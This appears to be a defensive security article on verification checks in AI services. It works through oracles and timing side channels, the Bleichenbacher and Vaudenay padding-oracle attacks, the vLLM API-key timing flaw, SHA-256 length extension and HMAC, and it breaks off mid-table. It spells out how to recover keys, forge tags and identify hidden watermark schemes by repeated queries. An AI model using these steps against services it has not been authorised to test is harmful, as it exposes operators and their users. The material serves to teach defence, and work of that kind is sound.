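# Custom verification mechanisms in AI services that outsiders can query: how they fail, which standard designs exist, and what public review adds

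## What these mechanisms are and why a secret design does not protect them

A company that sells access to a language model over the internet has to decide whether to act on each request it receives. In the simplest arrangement, each request carries an API key, a long string of characters that the company issued to a paying customer. A program compares the string with the company's records and replies "accepted" or "rejected". Anyone with an internet connection can send a request, and the comparison itself does not stop someone from trying a million different strings and recording every reply.

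A *verification mechanism*, or *check*, is a program that accepts or rejects what somebody submits, such as a key, a message, a piece of text, or a proof that a computer carried out some calculation. A *caller* is any person or program that can send requests to the service. A caller is untrusted if the company cannot rely on its honesty, and nearly all callers of a public service are untrusted. Some checks follow a published standard that outside specialists have analysed for years. Others are *custom* checks that engineers built for one service, and quite possibly nobody outside the company has ever looked at them.

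### Keys, tags and leaks

Many checks use a *secret key*, a value known only to the service or to the service and one legitimate user. In a sound design, the key is a long random number, and the security of the check depends only on keeping the key secret.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Suppose a company gives a caller a note granting access to its largest model until Friday. The server computes a tag for the note and sends both to the caller. When the caller sends them back, the server computes the tag again from the note and checks that the two tags match. A caller who changes Friday to Sunday cannot compute the matching tag without the key. A matching tag therefore shows that nobody has forged or altered the note, though the caller can still read it.

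*Authenticated encryption with associated data* (AEAD) hides a message and detects tampering in one operation. It also covers associated data, which stays unencrypted, such as the account and session the message belongs to. The server must supply the same associated data to decrypt the message. If the ciphertext or the associated data has changed at all, decryption fails and returns nothing. AEAD protects only the data the designer included, so if the designer left out the account, a ciphertext made for one account will also decrypt under another.

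That omission allows a *replay*, in which a caller resubmits a genuine, unaltered item where its issuer never meant it to work. The blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a recent case in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rejected every altered block of encrypted model reasoning but accepted unaltered blocks from a different account.

An *oracle* is a service whose answers to chosen queries reveal something about a secret, or about the boundary between what a check accepts and rejects. Every check that answers is therefore an oracle to some degree. A plain "rejected" in reply to a wrong API key reveals very little, since the caller learns only that one string out of an enormous number is wrong. A check becomes a problem when it reveals more than the verdict. A *side channel* is information that leaks through timing, length, cost or error messages instead of through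 the answer itself. MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The verdict on an API key revealed nothing extra, but the comparison behind it took longer the more characters the caller had right. Someone who timed many attempts could tell when a guess had gained another correct character, and so could assemble a valid key piece by piece. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.0rc2, and the entry listed no exploitation when it appeared.

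### Four kinds of check

The checks in AI services fall into four kinds, according to what they test.

- Key-based checks test a credential or a message against a secret key, as with API keys, session tokens and encrypted reasoning blocks.
- Watermark detectors use a secret key to test whether a text or image carries a hidden statistical mark that the model left while producing it.
- Safety classifiers are trained models that judge the content of a request or an answer and decide whether to block it.
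- Computation checks test whether a machine did a piece of work as claimed, for instance whether a rented server really ran the model that the customer paid for.

Only the key-based checks have settled standard designs. MACs such as HMAC and AEAD schemes such as AES-GCM are published, cryptographers have tried to break them for many years, and ordinary software libraries include them.

Many watermarking schemes have been published, but there is no agreement on which is best. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing schemes against an attacker who reads the design and then chooses whether to erase the mark or forge it. By their measure, all eight failed against one attack or the other. They were presenting a rival scheme, so their results call for some caution, but the field does seem unsettled. Safety classifiers have no standard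 construction. Where a classifier draws the line depends on its training, and it has no short key on which its security could rest. For computation checks, cryptographers have published proof systems with mathematical arguments for their soundness, but fitting one to a large model is still largely custom work.

So the advice to use a standard is complete for one kind of check and only partial for the other three. But the reasons behind it apply to all four and predate computers.

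### Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's law

In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article that set out six requirements for any cipher system an army meant to use over a long period. The second and best remembered is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and the enemy should be able to capture it without harm to its users. By secrecy he meant that of the material part of the system, the tables, codebooks and machines, and not that of the key. He excluded reliance on this kind of secrecy because too many people have to hold these things, and any engagement in which one of them takes part could expose them. An AI company's equivalents would be source code, internal documents and the memories of former employees.

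In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern wording of the principle, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and the designer should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public. Claude Shannon, who gave the theory of ciphers a mathematical basis, summarized this as "the enemy knows the system".

The third of the six requirements, which matters almost as much here, demands among other things that users be able to change the key at will. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget this clause and how it interacts with the famous requirement. A company whose key leaks can issue a new one, but if its secret design leaks, it has to invent, build and deploy another while the old one keeps running. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002)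 concludes that a design that must stay hidden is really part of the key, and that its owner should treat it as such. Such a design makes a bad key because it is hard to replace and known to everyone who worked on it.

If a secret design is treated as a key, nobody can say how strong that key is. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. The odds of guessing a random key can be calculated. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and an attacker who tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. No similar calculation gives the chance that a stranger will work out how a particular team combined a hash, a timestamp and a customer number.

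Kerckhoffs's principle sets out what a designer should assume about the attacker, but it does not establish whether the design is good. Designers are poor judges of that, because anyone, from a beginner to an expert, can create a scheme that they themselves cannot break. The novelist Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, although *Schneier's Law* traces the idea back to Charles Babbage, who noted in 1864 that everybody with a slight knowledge of ciphers is convinced they can construct an unbreakable one. Schneier objects that people offer their failure to break their own scheme as proof that nobody can. A reader's comment under the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a cipher he thought would defeat any government, and years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

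Ordinary testing does not help much. A functional test can show that a file encrypts and decrypts correctly, but *Security in the Real World* points out that it cannot show whether the encryption is secure, because the faults that matter appear only when an adversary causes them. Repairing a scheme after each break is not much better. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, compares it to an engineer whose first three bridges collapsed, each a little later than the one before, and whose fourth has stood for a month. Similarly, a long history of patches gives little reason to trust a custom check.

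Together, Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's law favour published designs. Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that publishing a design should do no harm, not that anyone publish it. Schneier's law gives a reason to publish: if the designer's own confidence is weak evidence that a scheme is secure, better evidence has to come from other people trying to break it, and they need to see it to do that. A standard MAC has a long record of such attempts, which a scheme finished last month lacks, however clever the team behind it.

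A company does not necessarily gain much by posting its own custom design on a blog. In the 2002 essay, Schneier names two conditions under which publication is useful: a community able and willing to analyse the design, and other builders on the same side who can learn from the mistakes it finds. Simson Garfinkel, commenting on the same CERIAS essay as Felten, argued that open code is safer only if people actually audit it, find the flaws and get them fixed. The flawed comparison in vLLM was in code that anyone could read. Most builders benefit much more from adopting a design that others have already examined than from publishing a new one.

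There is an argument that openness also changes who does the looking. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model it as a game between hackers who report the flaws they find and hackers who exploit them. Both sorts have the same spread of skill. Each hacker picks one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system costs nothing and examining a closed one costs something. Among the hackers who choose a given system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability

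$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* a weight that rises with it. Exploiting a flaw usually pays better than reporting it. The hackers who will bear the extra cost of a closed system are therefore disproportionately the ones who mean to exploit what they find there. Given enough hackers, Park and Park prove that in every equilibrium (a state in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently) an open system is more likely than a closed one to have its flaw found first by someone who reports it, and less likely to have it found first by someone who exploits it.

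The paper describes its model as stylised. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine an open system at no cost, and it does not carry over directly if everyone faces even a small cost. It also requires enough hackers to take part. When five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below one per cent, but a token format in a small AI product may well attract fewer. "Open" in the model also covers more than documentation, for example a promise not to sue researchers, or payment for their reports. The model explains why a closed design might attract the wrong visitors, but it does not measure how large the effect is for any real service.

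### The case for keeping the design secret

The slogan "no security through obscurity" is overstated. The CERIAS essay, whose author admits helping to spread the phrase, makes the best case against it. Defence aims to increase the work an attacker must do and, secondarily, the chance of noticing the attack. A hidden design does both, because an attacker must probe the check to learn how it works before breaking it, and a watchful operator can see the probing. Many systems with undiscovered flaws are safe in practice for this reason.

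Disclosing a watermark's design can help attackers. In tests by Carmona and colleagues, the attacker picks the right attack by reading the published design. Sometimes few outsiders benefit from disclosure, too. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in a 2004 article, summarised in the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, that disclosure tends to help attackers and not defenders when the defenders are identifiable and under a single command that can make improvements. He had the military in mind, but his description also fits a check that one company built, runs and repairs for itself fairly well.

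In 1883, Kerckhoffs considered a similar question about the value of delaying an attacker. Some officers held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because battlefield orders go stale by then. He answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out the key can immediately read every later message that uses it. The second problem is worse for a hidden design, because an attacker who discovers it once can use that knowledge for as long as the design remains in service.

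An attacker's time is probably getting cheaper as well. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) reports thirteen codebreaking results with a total language-model cost of less than 1,000 US dollars. One of them concerned a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. That figure excludes the computing needed to carry out the attacks, and analysing a cipher is a different task from reconstructing a company's hidden check. Even so, relying on attackers to lack patience or expertise probably gives less protection than it did a few years ago.

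The CERIAS essay itself ends by warning vendors not to depend on secrecy as their primary protection. Secrecy is therefore still legitimate as an added layer for a check that would hold without it.

### What repeated queries do to a hidden design

Even as an added layer, secrecy protects a check less and less when anyone can query it. Swire (2001) explains why in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, using the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder, badly against the second if the first survived to describe it, and not at all once somebody has posted a map. According to Swire, the value of hiding a defence depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share it. All three factors favour the attacker in a public AI service, because attempts cost next to nothing, each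 one brings a reply, and callers can share what they learn in an afternoon. Suspending accounts does little to deter a caller who has many of them. Swire makes a similar point about software that freezes permanently when someone tampers with it, since a hacker with many copies does not mind losing a few.

An attacker can learn a little about the check's design from each reply. Suppose the attacker has listed a thousand plausible designs. If half of them would accept a certain input and half would reject it, submitting that input cuts the list to five hundred. Ten such queries would cut it to one, because two to the tenth power is 1,024. Real queries seldom split the list so evenly, and the true design may not be on it at first, so the attacker will need more than ten queries, but still a feasible number. Carmona and colleagues cite work in which outsiders identified an undisclosed watermarking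 scheme from a few queries, so they assume throughout that the attacker knows the design.

A random key used with a good standard design is much harder to discover through repeated queries. A wrong guess at a 128-bit key rules out only one of 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and cryptographers design MACs so that no known practical attack does much better, even with a large collection of valid tags to study. Queries that would reveal a hidden design in a day leave the key about as secret as before. Swire's defender can also move the pits between attacks, so that what attackers learned earlier no longer helps them. Changing a key has the same effect and takes little work, whereas no engineering team will keep changing a design every few days.

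Swire distinguishes hidden monitoring from other kinds of secrecy because it survives repeated attack. An intruder discovers a pit by falling into it but can walk past a hidden camera without learning anything. An operator can therefore usefully keep secret the rules it uses to monitor traffic and identify suspicious callers, as long as it doesn't reveal them by reacting immediately and visibly each time a caller triggers one.

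## Working out how much each answer reveals

A random key stays secret under repeated queries only if each reply reveals as little as the designer assumed. The designer can test that assumption before building anything by estimating how many queries an attacker would need to learn the key.

### Counting queries for a 16-byte tag

An attacker who wants a server to accept their own message may need a valid 16-byte MAC tag for it. If the server replies only "accepted" or "rejected", the attacker has to search 2^128 possible values, which is as infeasible as guessing a 128-bit key.

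If the reply also reveals how many bytes at the start of the guess are correct, the attacker can guess the tag one byte at a time instead of all at once. The attacker tries values for the first byte until the count rises to one, keeps that value, and moves on to the second byte. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so the whole 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096, and about half that on average. This works even though the tag is just as long and the MAC algorithm just as strong as before.

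How far the count falls depends on the size of the pieces. If an error message revealed only which 8-byte half of the tag was wrong, the attacker would face two searches of 2^64 values each. That is about 3.7 × 10^19 queries in all, still far too many to send over a network. A score is much worse. If the server reports how many of the 128 bits match, the attacker can submit any guess, then flip one bit at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. That takes 129 queries. (Scores from watermark detectors raise a similar problem, though a less tidy one.)

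A yes/no reply reveals at most one bit, so a service that replaces its key after twenty such replies reveals at most twenty bits of each key. Attackers usually learn much less, because most guesses are wrong and a nearly certain "no" carries little information.

### Adding noise

Few servers print the number of correct bytes, but some reveal it through timing, as vLLM's key check reportedly did. A simple string comparison stops at the first mismatch, so each correct byte before it delays the rejection slightly. The attacker has to detect this delay among much larger variations in response time caused by network traffic and other work on the server.

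Call the difference in mean response time δ, and the standard deviation of a single response time σ. The average of *n* response times has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the attacker wants the true difference to be *z* standard errors wide, then δ = zσ√(2/n), which gives

$$n = \frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

samples of each of the two guesses. Because of the squares, halving the difference or doubling the noise makes the attacker's work four times as long.

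Suppose each correct byte adds 10 nanoseconds and the attacker wants *z* = 3. On a quiet local network, where σ might be 10 microseconds, the noise is 1,000 times the difference and *n* is 18 × 1,000², or 1.8 × 10^7 samples. Across the internet, with σ at 1 millisecond, the noise is 100,000 times the difference and *n* is 1.8 × 10^11. Each figure covers one candidate value of one byte, so testing 4,096 candidates takes about 7.4 × 10^10 requests on the local network and 7.4 × 10^14 across the internet. At a thousand requests per second, the first attack would take a little over two years and the second about 23,000 years.

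The formula is a rough guide and can be wrong in either direction. Three standard errors are enough to tell two guesses apart, but the attacker has to pick the right byte out of 256, and the chance that some wrong value will rank above the right one is up to about one in three. The attacker would have to retest the top-ranked values, which adds some queries.

Better statistics reduce the number of requests much further. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, measured a connection within Europe on which σ was 1.03 milliseconds. They needed 23,220 requests in total to detect a 10-microsecond difference with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The formula with *z* = 3 gives about 190,000 samples of each guess, which overstates the number needed more than tenfold. Some of the gap is due to their accuracy target, which was looser than three standard errors. They also used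 the "box test", which, as Morgan and Morgan explain in *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical*, compares the lower quantiles of the two sets of response times. This works better than comparing averages because network delays have a long upper tail and the fastest replies tend to vary less.

The same team found a way to remove most of the network noise. The attacker puts two requests in a single network packet, so they reach the server together, and looks only at which reply comes back first. Delays along the route affect both requests equally and cancel out. The server must process both requests at once, which the web protocol HTTP/2 allows. With about 40,000 pairs sent over the ordinary internet, Van Goethem and colleagues could detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds. For the same difference, the formula gives 1.8 billion samples of each guess when σ is 1 millisecond. Needing only 40,000 pairs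 corresponds to a σ of about 5 microseconds.

So a designer shouldn't assume that the internet will add a millisecond of noise. No single value of σ fits every service, but 10 microseconds is a safer starting point, and dividing the resulting count by a hundred leaves some margin for better statistical methods.

### Which timing flaws an attacker can measure

The estimate also depends on δ, which for string comparison is usually smaller than the 10 nanoseconds assumed above. In *TimeTrial*, Mayer and Sandin (2014) timed the comparison functions of several programming languages. Python's equality test took about 1.5 nanoseconds per byte on a small ARM board. On a laptop processor it took about 0.2 nanoseconds per 8-byte word, although they warn that such short intervals are hard to benchmark. The word size matters more than the speed. If a processor compares eight bytes in one step, the timing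 doesn't show whether the first three are right, so the attacker has to guess all eight at once, out of 2^64 possibilities.

Mayer and Sandin could distinguish differences of about 100 nanoseconds on a local network or between two rented machines in the same Amazon data centre, and about 1 microsecond across the internet. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007) had reported the same local figure but a coarser 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet. By either set of figures, an attacker cannot measure the comparison of two short strings on a modern server from a distance, but can on slower devices. On an Arduino, a hobbyist's microcontroller, each byte took 0.46 microseconds, for which the formula gives about 8,500 samples per candidate on a quiet local network.

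The timing flaws that matter most in practice come from branching, where the server does extra work for only some inputs. For example, a login page might look up the username first and check the password only if the user exists. An unknown username and a wrong password produce the same error message, but the wrong password takes longer to reject because the server has to hash it. Mayer and Sandin could detect a single ordinary hash computation across the internet, and bcrypt, a password hash that is slow by design, was trivial to detect. If a branch adds a millisecond, the formula gives 18 samples even with a millisecond of noise.

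Van Goethem and colleagues found a flaw of this kind at HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security bugs to companies. Searches of a company's private bug reports took longer when they found a match. A malicious web page could make a manager's browser run such searches, and an attacker needed fewer than 20 pairs of requests to learn whether a given word appeared in the reports. HackerOne told the team that eight people had reported a timing attack on the search page, but only the team's report earned a reward, because it was the first to demonstrate the attack was feasible.

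The formula shows why random delays are a weak remedy. Adding a random wait of up to 10 milliseconds to every reply raises σ from 1 millisecond to about 3. For the branch that takes an extra millisecond, the attacker then needs about 170 samples instead of 18, but every legitimate caller waits an extra 5 milliseconds on average. Doing the same work on every path removes the timing difference itself. For example, the login page can hash the submitted password whether or not the user exists. It also helps to check what information the server includes in its responses. Some web frameworks report their own processing time, which gives the attacker a measurement free of network noise.

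The same estimate applies to anything else a caller can measure that varies with a secret, such as the length of a model's reasoning.

### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA padding

An attacker needs no statistics to learn from error messages. The classic demonstration is Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*. The attack needed only one bit about each decrypted message, and servers were already sending that bit in their error messages. At the time, many people still regarded attacks that require a decryption service as theoretical, because no sensible server returns decrypted messages to strangers.

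In RSA, a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a number *m* by computing *c* = *m*^*e* mod *n*, where *n* and *e* are public and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Only the server can recover *m* from *c*. Under the standard of the time, senders had to format each message before encrypting it: a byte 00, a byte 02, at least eight non-zero filler bytes, another 00, and then the data. A server running SSL, the protocol that then secured web traffic, continued if the decrypted message had this format; otherwise it sent an alert and closed the connection.

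Suppose the attacker has recorded a ciphertext *c* and wants *m*. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a number *s* and sends *c* · *s*^*e* mod *n*. Because of how RSA works, this decrypts to *ms* mod *n*, so the attacker has multiplied the hidden message by a known number without seeing it.
2. The server nearly always rejects the result. When it accepts, the attacker knows that *ms* mod *n* begins with the bytes 00 and 02. In numbers, 2*B* ≤ *ms* mod *n* < 3*B*, where *B* = 2^(8(*k*−2)) and *k* is the length of *n* in bytes.
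3. That inequality confines *m* to a set of narrow intervals. A second successful *s* gives another set, and *m* must lie where the two overlap. Usually only one interval remains.
4. From then on, the attacker can choose each *s* so that an acceptance cuts the interval roughly in half. The attacker repeats this until the interval contains a single number, which is *m*.

Bleichenbacher estimates that the attack takes 3/*P* + 16*k*/*Q* queries, where *P* is the chance that a random number has the right format, *Q* is the chance that a number already beginning with 00 02 meets the rest of the format, and *k* is the key length in bytes. For a 1,024-bit key, *k* is 128, *Q* is at least 0.18, and *P* is about 0.18 × 2^−16, or one in 364,000. The first term then comes to about 1.1 million and the second to about 11,000. Nearly all the queries go into getting the first few acceptances, and relatively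 few go into the thousand or so halvings afterwards.

The total is roughly 2^20 queries. Bleichenbacher tested the attack on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, using an oracle he simulated, and it took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The count also depends on details that look harmless, such as the bit length of *n*. If that length is one more than a multiple of eight, a random number is far more likely to begin with 00 02, and about 2^13 (8,192) queries are enough.

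The attack recovers one message, not the server's private key, although the same method can also forge the server's signatures. In SSL, one message was enough to decrypt a whole session, because it contained the secret from which both sides derived the session's keys. The protocol had a strong authentication step, but it came after the server had revealed whether the message's format was right.

Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. The first checked only the format. The second also checked the message length and protocol version but sent different alerts for different failures, so the attack still worked. Only the third made all the checks without revealing which one had failed. Even identical alerts may not be enough. If a server verifies a signature only after the format check succeeds, a badly formatted message fails sooner than a well-formatted one with a bad signature,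 so the attacker can tell from the response time whether the format was valid. This branching flaw is serious because verifying a signature takes much longer than comparing a few bytes.

### Vaudenay's attack on block-cipher padding

Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described a similar weakness in encryption with a shared secret key, and exploiting it took about a thousandth as many queries.

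A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bytes at a time, eight in Vaudenay's main example. If a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender pads it with *n* bytes that each have the value *n*. A message one byte short ends in 01, and a message two bytes short ends in 02 02. In CBC, a common mode, the receiver decrypts each block with the key and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same value twice restores the original. The receiver then checks the padding. Vaudenay assumed an attacker who can find out whether that check succeeded.

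The attacker takes any block *y* from a recorded message, puts a block *r* of their choice in front of it, and sends both to the server. The server decrypts *y* to an intermediate value that the attacker can't see, then XORs that value with *r*.

Suppose that, in hexadecimal, the last hidden intermediate byte is 57 and the last byte of the ciphertext block that originally came before *y* was 3C.

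- The attacker sends versions of *r* whose last byte is 00, 01, 02 and so on. The server rejects them, because 57 XOR 00 is 57, 57 XOR 01 is 56, and neither is valid padding.
- On the 87th try the last byte of *r* is 56. The server computes 57 XOR 56 = 01, which is valid padding, and accepts.
- The attacker now knows that the hidden byte XOR 56 equals 01, so the hidden byte is 56 XOR 01 = 57.
- The original message byte is the hidden byte XOR the original preceding byte, 57 XOR 3C = 6B, which is the letter "k".

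Occasionally the server accepts because the block ends in 02 02 or a longer valid padding. The attacker can detect this by changing the second-last byte of *r* and querying again, since only 01 padding stays valid after that change. For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of *r* to 57 XOR 02 = 55, so the block ends in 02, and tries values for the second-last byte until the server accepts 02 02.

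Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so an 8-byte block takes 1,024 and a message of *N* blocks takes 1,024*N*. An attacker could decrypt an 80-byte message in about 10,000 requests. A longer encryption key, such as one of 256 bits, would not increase that number, because the attacker never tries to find the key.

How much an attacker can learn depends on what the server does after a failure. TLS, the successor to SSL, treated a padding error as fatal and ended the session. Vaudenay calls this a "bomb oracle" because it stops working after the first negative reply. The attacker gets one guess per session, with a 1-in-256 chance of learning the last byte and a 1-in-65,536 chance of learning the last two. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent the error as a warning and kept the session open, so the full attack applied. A MAC didn't protect TLS, because the sender computed it before adding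 the padding and the receiver therefore had to check the padding first.

Vaudenay tried several repairs to the encryption mode, including encrypting everything twice, and showed that similar attacks broke them. He settled on authenticating the padded message, so that the receiver rejects any altered ciphertext before looking at the padding. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for authenticated encryption on the same grounds. Making the error messages identical would have been less reliable, because Mayer and Sandin later built a version of the attack that used only response times, and it worked against a mock server.

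### The API-key comparison in vLLM

The timing flaw in the model server vLLM, described earlier, is a good test of the formula. MITRE published it in the public catalogue as CVE-2025-59425 on 7 October 2025. The developers' advisory, vLLM's *API key authentication vulnerable to timing attack* (2025), rates its severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10, and its attack complexity as low. The advisory lists version 0.11.0 as both affected and patched, while MITRE places the fix in 0.11.0rc2, a test release before the final 0.11.0.

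The advisory shows the faulty line, which uses Python's ordinary membership test to check whether the submitted key is in the collection of valid ones. With noise of 10 microseconds and the 1.5 nanoseconds per byte that Mayer and Sandin measured on the slow ARM board, a figure that favors the attacker, the formula gives 8 × 10^8 samples per candidate. For a 16-byte key, that is about 3.3 × 10^12 requests, or roughly a century at a thousand per second. If the server accepts paired requests over HTTP/2, the noise might fall to 5 microseconds and the time to about 26 years. On a processor that compares eight bytes at once, the attacker would also have to guess eight bytes at a time.

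The flaw may have been smaller still, because the printed line doesn't show whether the valid keys are in a list or a set. Python compares the submitted string with each key in a list, but it searches a set by hash value and compares characters only when the hashes match, so a nearly correct guess takes no longer than a completely wrong one. In either case, "low complexity" looks wrong for an attacker on the network, although someone able to run programs on the same machine would face much less timing noise.

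The developers were still right to fix it, because the remedy takes almost no effort. A constant-time comparison XORs every pair of bytes, combines the results, and checks the combined result only at the end, so the time it takes does not depend on where the first mismatch is. Python provides one as `hmac.compare_digest`. Most such functions return early if the lengths differ, which reveals the length of the key but nothing else about it. Mayer and Sandin also cite evidence that some compilers optimise such code back into a version that leaks.

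According to the security company Miggo, the patch hashes the submitted key, then compares the result in constant time with stored hashes of the valid keys. A later vLLM source file, *server_utils*, hashes the stored keys with the standard hash function SHA-256. Hashing first is a useful second precaution because changing one byte of a guess changes the whole hash unpredictably, so the attacker can no longer improve a guess one byte at a time.

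Another flaw in the same software shows that a severity rating reveals little about how easily a leak can be measured. To save work, vLLM can store its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. The reply then arrives sooner, so a caller can learn whether someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, reports that for shared openings of eight tokens (short pieces of text), response times separated reused from fresh results with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reused result looks faster than a randomly chosen fresh one. If the times follow a normal distribution, 0.99 means that δ is about 3.3 times σ, and the formula gives fewer than two samples. The entry still rates the flaw low. Severity ratings depend on what an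 attacker stands to gain as well as how easily they can gain it, so a designer needs the query count separately.

### Query counts by type of answer

The table applies these estimates to one 16-byte key. Each count is the most the attacker would need, except for the RSA row, which gives Bleichenbacher's typical figure. The two padding rows assume the attacker has recorded the encrypted key. The timing rows use *z* = 3.

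| What the reply reveals | Queries | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform yes/no, in constant time | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^28 years |
| Distinct errors for each 8-byte half | 3.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 billion years |
| Distinct errors showing the first wrong byte | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| Padding error, key encrypted in one CBC block | about 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| Padding error, key encrypted with 1,024-bit RSA | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
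| Score counting the correct bits | 129 | 0.1 seconds |
| Timing, 10 ns per byte, σ = 1 ms | 7.4 × 10^14 | 23,000 years |
| Timing, 10 ns per byte, σ = 10 µs | 7.4 × 10^10 | 2.3 years |
| Timing, 1 µs per byte, σ = 10 µs | 7.4 million | 2 hours |

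## Choosing a standard design and avoiding the usual mistakes around it

An attacker who gets only a uniform yes/no reply needs up to 2^128 guesses to find a valid 16-byte tag, provided that guessing is the only way to get one. If the tag's construction is badly designed, the attacker may be able to compute a valid tag instead, and limiting what the server's replies reveal won't prevent that.

### How a caller can extend a home-made tag

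Suppose an engineer needs a MAC and has SHA-256 to hand, which turns any input into 32 bytes. The obvious construction puts the secret key in front of the message and hashes the two together:

tag = SHA-256(key ‖ message),

where ‖ means "followed by". It looks sound. Nobody knows how to run SHA-256 backwards to find the key, and changing one byte of the message changes the whole tag. Yet a caller who has one valid message and its tag can produce a valid tag for a longer message without the key.

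The weakness comes from how SHA-256 processes its input. It keeps a 32-byte internal state, which starts at a fixed public value, and mixes each 64-byte block of input into that state with a public function *f*. Its output is the state after the last block. It fills that block with padding, which consists of the byte 80 (in hexadecimal), then zeros, then the length of the input in bits.

Take a 16-byte key and the 18-byte message `user=ann&tier=free`.

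1. Key and message come to 34 bytes, so SHA-256 adds 30 bytes of padding to make one 64-byte block. The tag *T* is the state after that block. The server gives Ann the message and *T*.
2. Ann writes a new message: the old one, then the same 30 bytes of padding, then `&tier=paid`. It is 58 bytes long.
3. To check it, the server puts the key in front and starts hashing. The first 64 bytes are exactly the block it hashed before, so its state after them is *T*, which Ann already has.
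4. Only `&tier=paid` and some new padding remain, and Ann knows both. She computes *T*′ = *f*(*T*, second block) on her own computer. The server arrives at the same value and accepts.

The program behind the check then finds two values for `tier`, the first followed by some unreadable bytes. Many parsers keep the last value, in which case the service treats Ann as a paying customer. She needs the key's length to get the padding right. If she doesn't know it, she can try each length in turn, which takes at most 64 requests for keys of up to 64 bytes.

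The photo site Flickr made this mistake. Programs that used its API signed each request with the MD5 hash of a secret followed by the request's parameters. MD5 is an older hash function that works through its input in the same way. In September 2009, the security researchers Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo showed that anyone with one validly signed request could extend it into others that Flickr would accept. They found the same scheme at several other services, including Scribd and Vimeo.

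Flickr's scheme had a second flaw in that it joined parameter names and values without separators, so `bar=2&foo=1` and `bar=2foo1` both became `bar2foo1` and had the same signature. This let the attackers put all the original parameters and the padding into the value of one harmless parameter and add their own parameters after it.

### How HMAC prevents the extension

HMAC hashes twice, with the key in both steps:

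$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,m) = H\big((K' \oplus \mathit{opad}) \,\|\, H((K' \oplus \mathit{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and *K*′ is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes. The constants *ipad* and *opad* are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, each repeated 64 times, and ⊕ is XOR.

The inner hash has the same form as the home-made tag, and Ann could extend it if she saw it, but it never leaves the server. She sees only the outer hash. She can extend that one, but the result isn't a valid tag for any message, because it is the hash of a key block, a 32-byte inner result and some further bytes, whereas the server always computes the outer hash from a key block and exactly 32 bytes.

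Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published HMAC in 1996 with a proof that relates its security to stated properties of the hash function. Researchers have been able to produce pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash since 2004, but this has not led to a practical forgery of HMAC with MD5.

Moving the key to the end of the input in a home-made tag stops length extension but creates a different problem. If an attacker finds two messages of equal length with the same hash, the two will normally have the same tag as well, and the attacker can search for such a pair without querying the server. With MD5 that search takes seconds. HMAC takes one line in most programming languages, so there is little reason to look for a better patch.

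HMAC would not have fixed Flickr's missing separators, though, because different requests that both concatenate to `bar2foo1` would still get the same HMAC. HMAC guarantees that nobody altered a string of bytes, but the implementer still has to make sure that the string can be read in only one way.

### Which standard fits which job

| Job | Standard | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the implementer |
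|---|---|---|---|
| Caller login | OAuth 2.1 with short-lived signed tokens | A trusted login server issued this token, for this service, with these permissions, until this time | Checking signature, service and expiry on every route; deciding what each permission allows |
| Messages between services that share a key | HMAC with SHA-256 | A holder of the key made the message, and nobody has altered it | Unambiguous encoding; rejecting old messages; constant-time comparison; distributing the key |
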